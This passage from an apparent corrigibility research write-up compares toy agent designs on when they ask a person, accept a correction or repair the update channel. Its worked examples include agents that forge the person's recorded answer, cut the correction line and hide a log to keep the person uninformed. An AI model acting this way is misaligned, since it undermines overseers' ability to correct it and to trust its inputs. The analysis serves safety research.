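How the fixed-reward learner responds depends on its model of the person. Suppose it assumes that each answer independently has a 10% chance of being wrong. The first answer, "w", made it 90% sure of $w$. The correction takes it back to even odds, where it still prefers $w$. It would switch only if it thought corrections were wrong less than about 8.7% of the time.

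That caution is sometimes good for the user. Switching from $w$ to $v$ gains the user 3 if the correction is right and loses them 3.5 if it is wrong, so an agent that always obeys helps the user on average only if corrections are right more than 7/13 (about 54%) of the time. Hudson also warns that people could use an update channel to redirect a broadly beneficial goal to serve private interests, so it matters who controls the channel.

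The last two designs pass every test in the table, but the tests are easy because each involves a single decision and a person who knows the truth. Carey and Everitt reviewed earlier algorithms for accepting corrective instructions and found none that worked in all plausible toy examples.

### Cheaper questions

Removing the penalty for asking questions changes very little. The agent that is rewarded for the recorded answer still forges, since 2.9 is more than 2. The agent that foresees a change of aim still blocks. The compensated agent and the one that ignores change become indifferent between asking and not asking, but any penalty, however small, stops them from asking. Only the agent with the coin clearly improves, because it asks the person when the penalty is less than 0.1.

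*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* proposes giving an agent that shuts down the reward it would have expected if it had avoided shutdown. Applied to a change of reward, this compensation would make up the 0.2 lost if the answer was "v", but would add nothing if the answer was "w", because the reward would not change. Asking would then be worth 2.9 on average, still less than 3.

If designers gave the compensated agent a bonus of more than 0.2 per question, it would ask. But it would ask just as readily if it already knew the answer, because its reason for asking would be the bonus, not the information.

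Raising the penalty for asking matters more, because above 1.5 the fixed-reward learner stops asking and acts on $w$. Designers who set it above that level to save the user's time end up with an agent that neither asks nor repairs. Raising the penalty for forgery is more useful. Above 1.2, even the agent rewarded for the recorded answer asks honestly, though higher stakes would require a higher penalty.

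### An unreliable answerer

Now let the person be wrong with probability $e$, whichever utility is right. Following the answer is worth

$$\tfrac12(3-5e)+\tfrac12(1-1.5e)-0.2=1.8-3.25e$$

to the user. A fixed-reward learner that knows $e$ asks as long as this is more than 0.5, which means as long as the person is wrong less than 40% of the time.

The counterfactual learner doesn't allow for the person's mistakes if the person would have made the same ones under the default policy, and the causally indifferent agent doesn't allow for them either. Both expect 1.8 from asking, however unreliable the person is:

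| How often the person is wrong | User gets from the fixed-reward learner | User gets from the counterfactual or causally indifferent agent |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 10% | 1.475 | 1.475 |
| 40% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 50% | 0.5 (it doesn't ask) | 0.175 |

The designs differ more sharply if the agent can reduce the errors. Suppose the person is guessing because they haven't read a log, and the agent can show it to them by giving up 0.1 in reward. The fixed-reward learner expects 1.7 if it shows the log and then asks, compared with 0.5 if it acts at once, so it shows the log. It does the same with Hudson's transformation. The causally indifferent agent gains nothing from a better-informed person, so it doesn't give up the 0.1 to show the log.

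The counterfactual learner may even prefer to hide the log. If the person would not have read it under the default policy, the agent is trying to learn the guess they would have made, and an answer given after reading the log is no evidence of that guess. If the person were about to open the log, this agent would accept a loss of up to 1.3 to prevent it. It therefore has an incentive to keep the person uninformed, even though it has none to change which reward is right.

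To behave well, the fixed-reward learner needs to know how reliable the person is. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* and *Value of Information* both use a language model to simulate how a person would reply. If such a simulation gave wrong answers 45% of the time for a person who is always right, the learner would not ask, and the user would get 0.5 instead of 1.8.

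The agents that start with $w$ and the one that forges make the same choices when the person is unreliable, because none of them asks even when the person is reliable.

### A confident prior

The agents that start with $w$ still don't ask when their certainty about the goal is replaced with the learners' even odds. If they score every outcome by an even mixture of $v$ and $w$, pursuing $w$ is worth 0.5 and pursuing $v$ is worth 0.25. For the compensated agent and the one that ignores change, acting is worth 0.5 and asking is worth 0.3, so neither asks. The agent that foresees a change expects 0.375 if it allows the correction and 0.4 if it cuts the line, so it still blocks the correction, but by a small margin. Armstrong's naive cake-or-death agent avoided asking for the same reason.

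Giving the learners more confidence has a much larger effect. With a penalty of 0.2 per question, the fixed-reward learner stops asking once it is more than about 93% sure of $w$ or 94% sure of $v$. At 95% sure of $w$, it values acting at 2.75 and asking at 2.7, so it acts at once and won't give up any reward to fix a broken line. If the confidence is justified, the user loses nothing. If the odds were really even, the user gets 0.5, the same as from an indifferent agent.

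An unrequested correction can then make the learner worse for the user than the compensated agent. Suppose the user sends an answer that both agents know has a 10% chance of being wrong. If the answer is "v", the learner's belief in $v$ rises from 5% to about 32%, which is too low to change its plan. It pursues $w$ whatever the user says, and the user still gets 0.5. The compensated agent follows the answer, and the user gets 1.675.

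The same prior affects the counterfactual learner if the confidence is about what the person would have said. It doesn't affect the causally indifferent agent, which still asks because its designers fixed its weights as equal, whatever it comes to believe. The agent rewarded for the recorded answer still forges that answer unless it is at least 98% sure that $w$ is right.

Hudson's transformation helps most in this case. The transformed learner is too confident to ask and won't repair the line, but it accepts an update to pursue $v$ even though its beliefs still favour $w$. With the same 10% chance of error, the user gets 1.675 if the person sends the update unprompted and the line is working.
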